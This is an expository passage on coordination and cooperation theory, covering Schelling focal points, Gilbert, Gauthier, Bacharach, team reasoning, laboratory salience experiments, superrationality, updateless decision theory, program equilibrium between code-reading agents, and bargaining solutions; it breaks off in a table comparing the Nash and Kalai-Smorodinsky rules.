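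Lewis also explained how a lucky guess can turn into a convention. Once you have met at St Pancras, it stands out the next time. After many meetings it becomes common knowledge that people go there, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each person can then keep going to St Pancras simply because the others will.

In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert denied that salience by itself gives a rational player any reason to act. Suppose it is common knowledge that you and your friend are perfectly rational, that neither of you has any tendency to act without a reason, and that the Midland stands out. You should take the Midland if your friend will go to St Pancras, and your friend should go to St Pancras if you will take the Midland. But the same is true of the Great Central and Marylebone. To break the tie, you would need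 a reason to expect your friend to act on the fact that the Midland stands out, and your friend has a reason to expect the same of you only if you have one.

Gilbert's argument is compatible with Lewis's explanation of ordinary behaviour. If people tend to choose what stands out, this is evidence about what your friend will do, and you should use it. But your reason then comes from the tendency. If two players had no such tendency and knew it, the fact that one line is busier would not help them choose the same one.

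Schelling's own answer is more practical. He argues that players cannot do better than chance without some rule, so it is rational for them to follow the best one they can find. Sugden reads this as a recommendation to choose the salient option. On his reading, it is good advice for each player now because other people already tend to choose that option. The advice gets better as more people take it, and everybody does better if everybody takes it than if nobody does.

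This is a good argument for having the habit, but it doesn't fully answer Gilbert. Its first part relies on other people's tendencies, as Lewis's explanation did. And you would both be better off if you both followed the rule, but that doesn't show that your friend will follow it today. MacAskill found a similar gap between showing that a decision procedure is good to have and showing that each act it recommends is right.

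In *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games*, the psychologist Andrew Colman (1997) offers what he calls a conditional justification, based on the Stackelberg heuristic. You choose as though the other player will foresee your choice and make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, choosing high then brings you 2 and choosing low brings you 1, so you choose high.

Whether this reasoning is justified depends on how well the other player can predict you. It works with an exact copy of you, at least if you accept evidential or functional decision theory, but with a stranger it may be wishful thinking. The heuristic also can't choose between the lines by itself in the railway game, because a friend who foresaw your choice would give you 5 on either one.

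### Redescribing the game

Gauthier thought he could explain the choice of the Midland without letting rational players act on anything except payoffs. He imagines that the travellers notice their problem, which is that they have two equally good meeting places, and look for a way of describing the situation that leaves only one. The busier line stands out, so they describe their options as seeking what stands out or ignoring it. A traveller who ignores it picks a station at random. The payoffs are now:

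| | Friend seeks what stands out | Friend ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| You seek what stands out | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| You ignore it | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Gauthier then applies his Principle of Coordination, under which each player should do their part in an equilibrium if it is better for everyone than all the others. The best equilibrium in the table is the one in which you both seek what stands out, so you take the Midland and your friend goes to St Pancras.

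Sugden does not think that this principle follows from individual rationality. In Hi-Lo it requires the players to choose high, but the difficulty was to show that a rational player must. Gauthier does not need so strong a principle in his own table, because you never lose by seeking what stands out, and you gain if there is any chance that your friend is seeking it too. His argument depends mainly on the new description, which leaves out the option of going to Marylebone on purpose. If you put that option back, two travellers who both sought the *quieter* line would also get 5 each, so there would again be two equally good equilibria.

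So the travellers must both leave out the same option. Gauthier says they will, because they have to use the salient characteristic to redescribe the game. But Gilbert questions this. If it is rational to expect your friend to redescribe the game around the busier line, it should be just as rational to expect your friend to go there.

Sugden reaches much the same conclusion when he compares Gauthier with Schelling. Schelling's travellers choose the Midland because it stands out, while Gauthier's use the fact that it stands out to draw a new payoff table, from which they then choose the Midland. Gauthier adds this step because he believes that rational players cannot use information that isn't in the payoffs. Sugden observes that Gauthier never argues for this belief, and that his travellers need the same kind of "meeting of minds" that Schelling described.

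In the 1990s, Michael Bacharach made Gauthier's suggestion more useful by developing a theory of *variable frames*. A frame is the set of descriptions a player can use to think about the options. In one of Bacharach's games, two players each see a circle and nine triangles, and win if they mark the same shape. If neither player can tell the triangles apart in words, they have three options rather than ten. They can mark any shape at random and match one time in ten, mark a triangle at random and match one time in nine, or mark the circle and match every time. Neither player has to leave anything out, because a player who sees the triangles as all alike has no way to aim for a particular one.

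The same kind of arithmetic explains a game that Schelling thought particularly instructive. Two players must match on one of four options. Three are worth 10 each and the fourth is worth 9, and no labels distinguish the three tens. If both players aim for a ten, they match only a third of the time, for an average of about 3.3. If they both choose the nine, they get 9. Schelling therefore expected players to choose the least valuable option. If the fourth option were worth 3 instead, they would do slightly better to pick a ten at random.

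Frames can also differ between players. Suppose there are two circles and eight triangles, and you notice that one triangle is a little taller than the rest. If everyone who notices this marks the tall triangle, you will match whenever your partner has noticed it too. If everyone marks a circle, you will match half the time. So the tall triangle is the better choice only if more than half of all players notice it. To single out one answer, an option has to be both rare and easy to see.

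Bacharach's theory shows how players can turn a game with ten options and no obvious answer into one very like Hi-Lo. It doesn't explain why they choose the better equilibrium in Hi-Lo, because if your partner is going to mark a triangle at random, your best reply is still to mark a triangle.

### Asking what "we" should do

Sugden illustrates the remaining difficulty with a story about a football coach. Two team-mates can each go left or right. The team has a 10 per cent chance of scoring if they both go left, 11 per cent if they both go right, and none otherwise. The coach tells them both to go right. One player asks why he should. Going right is a good move for him only if his team-mate does the same, and the coach has given the team-mate no better reason than he gave the player.

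The player asks, "What should I do, given what I expect my team-mate to do?", while the coach asks, "What should we do?" According to theories of *team reasoning*, which Sugden and Bacharach developed from Hodgson's work, it can be rational for an individual to start from the coach's question. You list the possible combinations of choices, find the one that is best for the team, and do your part in it. In Hi-Lo there are four combinations, and the best is for both players to choose high. You reach this answer without estimating *p*, so you avoid the circular reasoning in which each player's choice depends on the other's.

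You still need some assurance that the other player is reasoning in this way. Suppose that a fraction *t* of people are team reasoners, and that everyone else always chooses low. High is then worth 2*t* and low 1 − *t*, so you should stick to your part of the plan only if *t* is more than 1/3. But *t* is a fact about people that you might learn from experience, and it doesn't depend on what the other player thinks you are about to do.

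Team reasoning also partly answers Gilbert. Each of her travellers looked for a reason to go to one station and found only that they should go where the other was going. Reasoning as a team, they can see that they need a rule that will bring them together, and that tossing coins is a poor one. "Go to the busier station" is much better, but "go to the quieter station" is just as good if they both think of it. Sugden's answer, taken from Schelling, is that if one clue is more obvious than any other, a player should use it without asking whether the clue itself is rational. That seems sensible, but it assumes that what is obvious to one player is obvious to the other. So team reasoning fully explains the choice in Hi-Lo, but in the railway game it still depends on a shared sense of what stands out.

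Bacharach thought that whether people see themselves as a team depends on how they frame the situation, so reasoning alone may not lead a person to ask the coach's question. Sugden prefers a version in which players keep their separate goals and do what they would have agreed to do if they could have bargained, and he interprets Gauthier's later moral theory this way. In either version, the players need a goal, or the terms of a possible agreement, before they can work out which combination of choices is best.

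### Picking, guessing and matching in the laboratory

These explanations predict different behaviour, and *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) used a method that can help separate them. Some people pick an option they like, others are paid for guessing what somebody picked, and a third group is paid for matching. An option has *primary salience* if people tend to pick it when nothing depends on their choice, and *secondary salience* if people expect others to pick it. If those trying to match choose the same options as the guessers, they are probably just predicting one another; if not, they may be looking for a rule that would work if everyone used it.

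Nicholas Bardsley, working with the same three economists, found both kinds of behaviour in 2010. Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 per cent guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match. Mannheim is the only city on the list that isn't a capital, so it makes sense as an answer to "which of these is different?" English participants had a similar list in which Calais was the odd one out, but most chose Paris instead, 51 per cent when guessing and 61 per cent when matching.

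The economists took this as evidence of skill, since each group had found its own way to coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less impressed. They gave students in San Diego sets of three cards, each with two American presidents and a Chinese city. Students shuffled their cards, so nobody could coordinate on the first or the last. Some of the names were famous and some were not. The city was always the odd one out, and the table gives the percentage of students who chose it in each task:

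| Set of cards | Picking | Guessing | Matching | Finding the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

When the options were two obscure presidents and an obscure city, most students who were trying to match chose the city, and they did so more often than the guessers. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, their choices were spread almost evenly, and a random pair would have matched only about a third of the time. Students easily found the odd one out when asked to, and if they had all used that rule, they would have matched more than four times in five. Instead, they apparently tried to predict which famous name others would find most striking, but no name stood out enough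 for this to work.

The people in these experiments all wanted the same outcome. When players want slightly different outcomes, salient options can lose much of their power. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student and to choose between Chicago's Sears Tower and a less famous skyscraper. When matching on either building would pay each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so random pairs would match 82 per cent of the time.

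In another version, one player would get $101 at the Sears Tower and $100 at the other building, and the partner would get the reverse. Only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. Random pairs from such a group would match 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they tossed coins. The extra dollar reduced each player's average winnings by about $30.

One explanation is *level-k* thinking, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A naive player goes to the building where they would get $101. A player who looks one step further expects a naive partner, so they go to the building where the partner would get $101. Two naive players therefore choose different buildings, and so do two players who both look one step further. When the payoffs are equal, a naive player has only the label to follow, and everyone who thinks further ahead will follow it too.

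The money was imaginary, so people may not have thought hard about losing it. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes. Higher stakes led more people to choose the salient option when the payoffs were equal, but did not improve coordination when the payoffs were unequal. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that the symmetry of the payoffs affects how people reason, and that a difference in interests may discourage them from thinking as a team.

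These results weaken one of Schelling's claims more than the others. He reported that when his respondents wanted different things, the person the focal point disfavoured "quite often" accepted it because the other would expect them to. This may still happen when an option is conspicuous enough, but a difference of one dollar was enough to make even the very conspicuous Sears Tower unreliable. Games in which everyone wants the same thing may therefore be a poor guide to whether agents with different values will converge on a focal point.

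### Prediction, standard or norm

Schelling describes two drivers approaching the same crossing in a desert where no law applies. They dislike each other, and neither thinks they owe the other anything. The one who has the other on her right may still slow down, because traffic laws elsewhere usually let the driver on the right go first, and she expects the other driver to rely on that rule.

Her choice is mainly a prediction, and it can be wrong. If the other driver comes from a country with the opposite rule, they may both stop, or both go. Focal reasoning also involves a modest standard of rationality, since she would be foolish to ignore a clue the other driver is likely to use merely because it has nothing to do with how much either of them minds waiting. The standard is to use the clue that will work with this driver, but she has to learn from experience which clue that is. Team reasoning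 sets a more demanding standard, which is to do her part in the best joint plan, but it applies only if she has reason to think the other driver is looking for such a plan too.

A social norm requires more than a focal point does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people comply with a social norm when they expect enough others to comply and also believe that enough others think people ought to. The driver in the desert only expects the other driver to act in a certain way. If she drove on, he would be alarmed, but on Schelling's description he would have no grounds to say that she had wronged him.

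Focal points can still grow into norms. Schelling notes that an army regiment or a college can keep its character for generations while all its members change, because newcomers learn what everybody expects and teach it to those who come after them. By then, a member who does things differently may face criticism as well as confusion, though the practice may have begun as an accident that caught everyone's attention. The driver who slows down in the desert can do so every time without believing that people who arrive from the right deserve to go first.

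## How correlated decisions can take the place of binding agreements

Unlike the drivers in the desert, the distant reasoners Newsome had in mind can't see each other. His reply to Sawin also relied on an idea he credited to Wei Dai, that decision theory has a lot in common with cooperative game theory. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. Agents in different galaxies can't sign contracts, so the comparison works only if something else can serve the same purpose.

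Dai's own comparison was narrower than Newsome's version, because Dai was discussing artificial agents that can inspect each other. Other LessWrong contributors had asked what two such agents could achieve if each knew the other's source code, the text of the program that determines what it does. Dai suggested that the agents could also build a new machine together, check that it ran a program they both accepted, and hand over everything they owned to it so that it could carry out their agreement. He conjectured that building this machine and knowing each other's source code make the same cooperation possible. Either method would replace a court, so cooperative game theory would apply to most dealings between agents of this kind.

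Dai had first suggested designing the joint machine by Bayesian aggregation, a way of combining several agents' views into one. He posted that proposal on SL4, a mailing list where the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places his posts between 2002 and 2008. He changed his mind because an agent that would do better alone has no reason to merge, and only a cooperative solution gives every party enough reason to join. Another contributor complained that Dai was assuming the agents could agree on terms. Dai answered that he was trying to get rid of courts, and that bargaining was a separate problem.

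Newsome's agents would have to rely on the correlation between their decisions because, unlike Dai's, they cannot verify each other's programs or transfer their property.

### The best outcome on the diagonal

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that ideal reasoners who face the same situation must reach the same answer, if reasoning alone determines it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect, so Hofstadter thought each of them should cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality.

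A causal decision theorist can accept that rational players always make the same choice and still hold that it is rational for them all to defect. To reach Hofstadter's conclusion, a player has to treat the rational choice as still open and count everyone else's matching choice as part of each option's outcome. Not everyone is willing to do this. When Hofstadter put a twenty-player version of the dilemma to his colleagues, Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, defected "with a sign of regret", as the computer scientist Fourny (2017) recalls in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*.

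*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) turns Hofstadter's idea into a rule. Superrational players consider only the outcomes in which everyone chooses the same act, which lie on the diagonal of the payoff table, and choose the act with the highest payoff there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, so they cooperate. In Hi-Lo they choose high without first estimating what the other player will do.

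The rule always gives an answer in a symmetric game, where the players could change places without altering the game. The players' payoffs are equal at each point on the diagonal, so they agree about which point is best. If two points tie for best, the players still need a focal point to choose between them. Fourny also proves that superrational players never get less than they could have guaranteed themselves. This is because an act that guarantees you at least 1 whatever the others do still gives you at least 1 if everybody chooses it, so the best outcome on the diagonal is worth at least 1.

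But the best outcome in a game may require the players to act differently from one another. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, each of several people can send in a letter, and if exactly one person does, that person wins $1,000,000. If they all do the same thing, nobody wins. Superrational players can do better by randomising, and Tohmé and Viglizzo show that with *n* players each should send a letter with probability 1/*n*. With twenty players, someone then wins about 38 per cent of the time, so each player's expected winnings are about $19,000. If they could make a binding agreement, they would draw lots to decide who sends the letter. Someone would win every time, and each player's expected winnings would be $50,000.

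Superrationality has more trouble when the players want different things. Two people would like to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet:

| | Other goes to boxing | Other goes to ballet |
|---|---|---|
| You go to boxing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You go to ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

You would like both of you to choose boxing, and the other person would like both of you to choose ballet. So no act is best for both of you, and Tohmé and Viglizzo conclude that the game has no superrational solution. Randomising doesn't help. If you must both choose boxing with the same probability, you want that probability to be 1 and the other person wants it to be 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give the two ideal probabilities as 1/3 and 2/3. Those are in fact the ones each player would like least, but the conclusion stands.)

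You could also describe the options as "go to my favourite" and "go to the other person's favourite". The game is now symmetric, and the rule does give an answer. You miss each other if you both go to your own favourite or both go to the other's. The best common policy is to each toss a coin, which is worth 0.75 to each of you, less than you would get by meeting at the event you like less. Whether two people are "in the same situation" therefore depends on how they describe it, as it did for Gauthier's travellers.

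In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Fourny extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric. He assumes that the players predict each other correctly, and would have done so whatever they had chosen. They can then rule out any outcome that gives a player less than that player could have guaranteed. After ruling some out, they work out the guarantees again from what remains, and continue. One of his games has these payoffs, with the first player choosing a row and the second a column:

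| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The first player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the second can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. If only these outcomes are possible, D guarantees the first player 6 and A guarantees the second player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. The ordinary Nash equilibrium is F and C, which is worse for both players than (6, 8).

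Fourny proves that when this procedure leaves an outcome, that outcome is the only one left and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. But sometimes no outcome is left, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 0 if neither swerves and 2 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each can guarantee 1 by swerving, which rules out the crash. With the crash ruled out, driving straight guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so the remaining outcomes are ruled out too. Under Hofstadter's rule, however, both drivers swerve.

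### When the other player is only somewhat like you

Few people will ever meet someone who reasons exactly as they do. Software is different, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, because people copy it all the time. An artificial agent might face a copy of itself, or an agent trained by the same method on similar data. An agent of the second kind may be similar to it without being identical.

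Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and *q* the probability that they cooperate if you defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating when 3*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

| *p* | *q* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | Cooperate |
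| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Defect |

In the second row, the players match 70 per cent of the time, just short of the five-sevenths needed to make cooperation the better choice. The last two rows show that the size of *p* and *q* matters as well as the difference between them, since a difference of 0.4 is enough in the third row but 0.45 is too little in the fourth. Defecting gains you 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so the correlation has to be stronger when the other player is likely to cooperate anyway.

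You can also think of this as uncertainty about how the other player decides. Suppose there is some chance that they reason exactly as you do, and that otherwise they cooperate half the time whatever you do. You should cooperate if the chance that they reason as you do is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Causal decision theorists would defect in every row, because they don't let *p* and *q* differ when you can't affect the other player. If you do let them differ, you face a practical difficulty, because you will make only one of the two choices and can't see what the other player would have done alongside the one you rejected.

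A more cautious approach is to assume only that the other player's choice might depend on yours. In his paper on symmetric games, Fourny describes a test that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass devised for this situation. The test rules out an act only if the act's best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can bring you 3 and defecting can bring you as little as 1, so cooperating passes. Defecting also passes, because it can bring you 5. A possible correlation makes cooperation defensible, but you need to know how strong the correlation is before you can say that cooperation is better.

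### Choosing for both rooms at once

Even exact copies may receive different information, as in the game with the red and blue buttons that led Dai to revise updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the original version, UDT1, an agent with input *X* returns the output *Y* that has the highest value of

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

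Here *E* is one way that everything the agent cares about might turn out, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it, and *M* is the probability that it will turn out like this if the algorithm returns *Y* when it receives *X*. The sum covers every possible *E*. In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent looks instead for the policy *f* that has the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

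The input *X* no longer appears in the formula, and the agent uses it only to look up what *f* prescribes.

Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program and want the same outcome. They are in separate rooms, each with a button 1 and a button 2. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and may give them different instructions. They each win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one obeys, but nothing if neither does.

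If Alice is told to press 1 and Bob is told to press 2, they have different inputs. A UDT1 agent in Alice's room asks what would follow if the algorithm returned "press 1" after being told to press 1. This fixes what Alice does but not what Bob does. If the agent acts only on payoffs that it can prove, it is stuck, because her obedience could lead to either $500 or $100. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible policies:

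| Policy | Both told 1 | Both told 2 | Told different buttons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Always press 1 | $500 | $0 | $100 | $175 |
| Always press 2 | $0 | $500 | $100 | $175 |
| Press the other button | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(The averages assume that all four combinations of instructions are equally likely.) The first policy is clearly best, so Alice and Bob both obey.

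This example makes UDT1 look a little worse than it is. McAllister's definition uses probabilities, and an agent that has them doesn't need a proof. Alice can see that obeying will bring her at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, whereas no such comparison favors either the red or the blue button.

Either way, UDT1.1 lets copies act on a joint plan that they never discussed. This works smoothly because the copies want the same thing. If a policy is best for everyone, no copy can gain by departing from it alone, since anything better for one would be better for all. The copies therefore need no contract. Dai himself called his fix straightforward where every agent already has both the same source code and the same preferences.

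When preferences differ, "the best policy" could mean the best for either player. You might avoid this ambiguity by having each player choose as though they didn't know which of the two they would be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 to you, and a policy under which the first player defects while the second cooperates is worth 2.5. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 7, the second policy would be worth 3.5. You would have to choose it, and cooperate for a payoff of 0 if you turned out to be the second player. You would accept this only if you still cared equally about both players' payoffs after learning which one you were, so this method again relies on shared preferences.

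### When both players expect the correlation

The test for a Nash equilibrium is whether any player could do better by changing their own choice while everyone else's stays fixed. This makes sense for independent players, but it rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2007 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a kind of equilibrium that allows for dependence between choices. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies it to agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. These agents may have different values, but each takes its own decision as evidence about what similar agents decide elsewhere.

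A *dependency equilibrium* starts with a set of probabilities for every combination of choices. From these you can work out what each player should expect to get given each choice they might make. The probabilities form an equilibrium if no player's choice has a lower expected payoff than another choice open to them. Here is an example for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
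|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| You defect | 2/15 | 8/15 |

If you cooperate, the other player also cooperates with probability 3/5, so cooperating is worth 1.8. If you defect, they cooperate with probability 1/5, and defecting is worth 1.8 too. The same is true for the other player. Neither choice is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

Mutual cooperation is one as well. Suppose that both players cooperate with a probability close to 1, and that otherwise they both defect. Given that you cooperate, you expect 3, and given that you defect, you expect 1. As the probability of defection shrinks to nothing, only cooperation remains, and it is the better choice. (You need to approach certainty gradually because ordinary probability theory doesn't tell you what to expect given something that has no chance of happening.)

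But mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If you think the other player will defect whatever you do, your best choice is to defect. So allowing for correlation gives players more equilibria to choose from, but does not settle what to do.

Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player might cooperate half the time while the second always cooperates. The first would then get 4 on average and the second 1.5, as in the lopsided contract that two players could sign if a court enforced it. Suppose both believe that if either departed from this plan, the other would defect. Each then expects at most 1 for departing from the plan, which is less than they expect for keeping to it, so both should keep to it.

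The definition specifies what the players would have to believe, but gives no reason for them to believe it. An exact copy has an obvious reason to expect a matching choice. It is much harder to see why the second player should expect that, if they cooperate, the first player will cooperate *half* the time, when many other combinations are also better for both than mutual defection.

### Programs that read each other

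A player who can read the other's source code has something better than an estimate of *p* and *q*. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning up the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and cares nothing about the other's streets. The payoffs, in thousands of units, are:

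| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 gives to its town | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither fund is selfish in the usual sense. The managers could sign a contract to give to climate work. They might get the same result without a contract if they left the decision to programs that could read each other's code.

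The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the original payoffs, if you and another player both submit this program, you each get 3. If you submitted any other program, your opponent's would defect, and you would get at most 1. Neither of you can gain by changing your program alone, so you are in a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. A causal decision theorist would have no objection to it, because the program you submit affects what the other one does.

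A single extra space in the code could make both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the funds' programs might have to differ anyway, since each would need code for its own kind of charitable work. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what another program does, however its code is written. If each program ran the other to find out what it does, the first would run the second, which would run the first again, and neither would ever finish.

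A program called εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating outright 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations will eventually reach one that cooperates outright. The simulation above it copies that choice, and so on up to the top, so both programs always cooperate. You would do worse by submitting a program that always defects, because εGroundedFairBot would cooperate with it only 1 per cent of the time, and you would earn an average of 1.04 instead of 3.

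Another kind of program searches for a proof that the other one will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. It may seem that two such programs would wait for each other forever, but they can cooperate too. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, each will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. You can establish this just by reading the code, so it is provable that *if* the statement has a proof, then it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that whenever a formal system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and they find it. (Real programs can't search forever, so researchers need a version of the theorem that takes the length of proofs into account.)

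This requires less similarity than Nesov's suggestion in the 2011 thread, where the two agents had to prove that they were equivalent to the same algorithm. These programs can be quite different, as long as each can prove the relevant fact about the other. However, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* warns that models of such "handshakes", in which updateless agents cooperate, have so far covered only special cases or relied on unrealistic assumptions.

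Readable code can also support agreements that involve chance. In the discussion of Dai's proposal, a contributor described how two programs could toss a coin that neither side can bias. Each player secretly puts a 0 or a 1 in their own program, and the programs add the two numbers. If the total is even, the coin is heads. As long as one player chose at random, heads and tails are equally likely, whatever the other did. The players must submit their programs at the same time, or the second to choose could read the first number and decide the result. A method like this would let the players in the Platonia dilemma draw lots properly.

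### What carries over from cooperative game theory

Unlike a contract, correlation does not protect cooperators from people who would rather defect. Suppose that 99 per cent of a population cooperate because they expect most others to reason as they do, and the remaining 1 per cent are causal decision theorists who defect. If everyone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against a random stranger, the cooperators get 2.97 on average and the defectors get 4.96. The cooperators still do better than if they had all defected, but nothing stops the defectors from exploiting them. A court could punish the defectors, and εGroundedFairBot would defect against them 99 per cent of the time. So agents that can read each other's code have the full enforcement that a contract provides. Agents that can't read it have that enforcement only among those whose decisions really are correlated.

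Cooperative game theory also lets the parties choose any outcome they could bring about together. Programs that can toss a shared coin have the same freedom. In Dai's version, the two players each propose a plan for the joint machine, along with a fallback for the machine to use on their behalf if the proposals differ. The contributors who worked through this model found that it can support any outcome, including lotteries between outcomes, that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means any feasible outcome worth at least 1 to each player. Superrational players have a much smaller choice, because they have to stay on the diagonal, where both expect the same payoff. They can reach 3 each, but they can't agree that one will get 4 and the other 1.5 unless they have a way to tell who is who. Correlated agents without a shared source of chance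 will also miss some of the outcomes that need one, as the players in the Platonia dilemma did.

It is less clear what happens to the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. When two people negotiate a contract, this is usually whatever each can get without the other. In the joint machine, it depends on the fallbacks that the players have written. Treutlein observes that agents who only reason about each other never negotiate, so it is hard to say what would count as failing to agree. One possibility is the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone follows only their own values. Another is a threat point, at which the players do whatever would most improve their bargaining position. Treutlein doubts that coercion should matter where nobody can make an explicit threat, but he also thinks it might matter for the same reason that bargaining does, and he leaves the question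 open.

With more than two agents, some of them may want to leave and make a separate deal. Suppose three people can share $300, but any two of them can take all of it if they agree. If they plan to take $100 each, two could leave out the third and take $150 each. The third could then offer one of those two $200 to switch, and so on. In cooperative game theory, an outcome is in the *core* if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. This game has no such outcome.

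Treutlein considers the case where each agent's payoff is the sum of what the others separately contribute to its goals, and finds that the core is never empty if the agents who remain respond to a departure with whichever of their Pareto-optimal options is worst for the group that left. If they instead return to a Nash equilibrium, the core may be empty. Two agents who cooperate may harm a third, who would then have been better off if nobody had cooperated.

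Correlation between agents' decisions makes it less clear what it means to leave a general compromise. If you decide to leave for a smaller group, agents who reason as you do may leave too, perhaps for groups that don't include you. The core is based on the assumption that a group can leave while outsiders only react. This assumption makes sense for a coalition with a contract, or for programs that have identified each other, but similar agents who reason in isolation may be unable to leave separately.

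Agents with readable code can therefore use much of cooperative game theory, and agents who are merely alike can use some of it. Newsome was right that there is a resemblance, but he wanted something that would determine an answer to an ethical question, and being able to enforce agreements doesn't determine which one to make. A court will enforce a contract that gives you 4 and the other player 1.5 as readily as one that gives you 3 each. Copies with the same preferences don't have this problem, because the same policy is best for all of them and their shared code breaks any ties. Agents with different preferences have to settle on an agreement before they can enforce it.

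Suppose that you and a stranger submit programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Your program will carry out the deal that gives you 4 and the stranger 1.5, and will defect if the stranger's program doesn't accept it. The stranger's program will accept only the deal that gives you 3 each. Both programs can read each other perfectly, and neither can break a promise. No deal is acceptable to both programs, so they both defect, and you and the stranger get 1 each.

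## Bargaining solutions as focal points between agents who want different things

Your program and the stranger's failed to reach a deal because each had one specific deal written into it. You could both have instead written in a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome from all those the parties could agree on. If you had chosen the same rule, the programs would have reached the same deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even two different rules from the four described below would have worked, because all four give each of you 3. They agree because the game is symmetric, and they can give different answers when the parties are in different positions.

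A rule may still be a better focal point than an outcome. Travellers can settle on a railway station because they both know which line is busier. Agents in different galaxies share no such local knowledge, but they may share some mathematics, so a simple enough rule might occur to all of them.

### One decision, four rules

Suppose you and a stranger must jointly back one of three projects. The first is worth 11 to you and nothing to the stranger, the second is worth 6 to you and 4 to the stranger, and the third is worth nothing to you and 5 to the stranger. You can also agree on a lottery between projects. If you don't agree, you both get 0, which is the disagreement point. On a graph with your payoff on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical, the possible deals fill a shape with corners at (0, 0), (11, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5). The Pareto-optimal deals lie along its outer edge,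 from (11, 0) through (6, 4) to (0, 5).

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain and makes it as large as possible, while the utilitarian rule picks the deal with the highest total gain.

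| Rule | Your payoff | Stranger's payoff | What you would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 4 | Back the second project |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.01 | 3.19 | Second project with 80% probability, otherwise the first |
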